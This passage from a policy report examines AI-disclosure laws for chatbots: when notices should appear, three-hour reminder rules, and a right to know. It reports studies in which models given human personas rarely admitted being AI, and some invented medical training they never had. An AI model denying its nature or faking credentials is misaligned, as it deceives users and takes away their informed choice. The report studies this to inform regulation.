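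The fourth point rests partly on one young person's final message before suicide. That message is a reason to test reminders carefully, but it does not show that reminders cause such deaths. The first point may not hold for young children, since some may not know they are talking to software. Those children have more to gain from an initial notice than adults who chose an AI companion.

Many heavy users would also never see a reminder that appears every three hours. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends 14 hours a week with it, but in New York that person would see only the notice at the start.

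A useful trial would compare a reminder that the companion is AI, a message suggesting a break, and no message. If both messages reduced dependence equally, the benefit probably came from the interruption. The trial should also measure distress, because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do more harm during emotional conversations. They suggest that companies may need to pause reminders at such times, which a law requiring reminders at fixed intervals does not allow.

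### Do chatbots admit to being AI?

A rule that requires disclosure when a customer asks whether they are talking to a machine works only if the chatbot answers truthfully. In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, asked six models 20 versions of this question under different instructions. They counted evasive answers as failures.

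| Instructions to the model | How often it said it was AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models |
| Play a human character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Less than half the time for most models |
| Play the character and never admit to being AI | Less than 1.5 percent of the time for every model |

Even when models had instructions to always disclose that they were AI if asked, they did so less than 25 percent of the time if they also had orders to hide their identity. The researchers tested GPT-4o and other models that newer ones have since surpassed, so current rates could be different.

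Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen models about their expertise without directly asking whether they were AI. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 percent of answers. When the instructions gave them a human profession, the share fell to 36.2 percent. Models playing a neurosurgeon acknowledged being AI in 24 percent of answers, and some described medical training they had never had.

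A specific instruction helped more than a general one. In a separate test with the neurosurgeon role, telling models to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised the share from 22.7 to 66.6 percent, while telling them to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2 percent.

A company that gives its assistant a human name and personality could therefore break Utah's law without meaning to. It should test the chatbot with the same instructions the chatbot will have when it serves customers. Regulators can also test it by posing as customers and asking whether they are talking to a machine. They would find violations more easily than shoppers can spot a missing bioengineered food disclosure.

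### When a notice should appear

No experiment appears to have compared all four possible times for a notice, so the table combines results from different settings.

| Time | Main evidence | What it means for the law |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Cut purchases in Luo and colleagues' experiment and responses in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but did not change persuasion when nearly everyone already knew | Supports notices when people might be misled, as in Maine and the EU |
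| On request | Most models in Gausen and colleagues' tests answered truthfully with neutral instructions, but not when playing a human | Supports Utah's rule only if companies ensure truthful answers |
| At intervals | No direct test | Does not yet support New York's or California's three-hour rules |
| At the end | Late disclosure reduced the loss of sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment | Does not support waiting, because the customer may already have decided |

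Gausen and colleagues point out that disclosure on request lets people enjoy a role-play without interruption and still check what they are talking to. But if 100 of 1,000 customers ask and the chatbot tells the truth half the time, just 50 learn that it is a machine. A notice at the start could reach all 1,000, so disclosure on request works better as an addition to that notice than as a replacement.

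Late disclosure is attractive to sellers and unfair to buyers because buyers decide without the information. Ballot and colleagues told participants the truth at the end of their experiment and let them withdraw their data. A customer who learns the truth only after buying would need a similar chance to cancel.

### Disclosure as something people are owed

Another argument for disclosure is that people are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, even if knowing doesn't change how they behave. Commenting on the 2019 cooperation experiment, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped that society would "default to a right to know in most situations" (quoted in Nature Middle East, 2019). Public Citizen similarly says that AI systems that pass as real people threaten people's agency and autonomy.

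On this view, the lost sales in 2019 do not count against disclosure, because many customers would not have bought from a machine had they known, and hiding the machine took that choice away from them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that an identity notice did not change how persuaded people were does not count against disclosure either, because people can know they are talking to a machine and still find its argument convincing.

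The best objection to requiring disclosure is that deception sometimes helps the person deceived. Players in the cooperation game could do better when they took a bot for a human, and Ballot and colleagues' chatbot reduced false health beliefs more when it posed as a person. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bots Are More Successful if They Impersonate Humans* suggests that automated help desks might work faster if they passed as human. It also reports the researchers' view that society will have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency.

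But a hidden chatbot can promote a false belief as easily as a correct one, and the person talking to it cannot tell which it is doing. Widespread deception could also make people suspicious of the humans who contact them. In the trust experiment, participants who had talked to a human adviser guessed that the adviser was an AI 53 percent of the time.

Vermont argued in court that consumers had a right to know, but that argument did not save its milk label. A state would do better to defend a chatbot notice as a way to prevent deception.

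The right supports an opening notice whenever people could be misled and a truthful answer whenever they ask, but it gives little support for reminding adults every three hours of something they already know. Those reminders have to be justified by their effects, which researchers have not yet measured.
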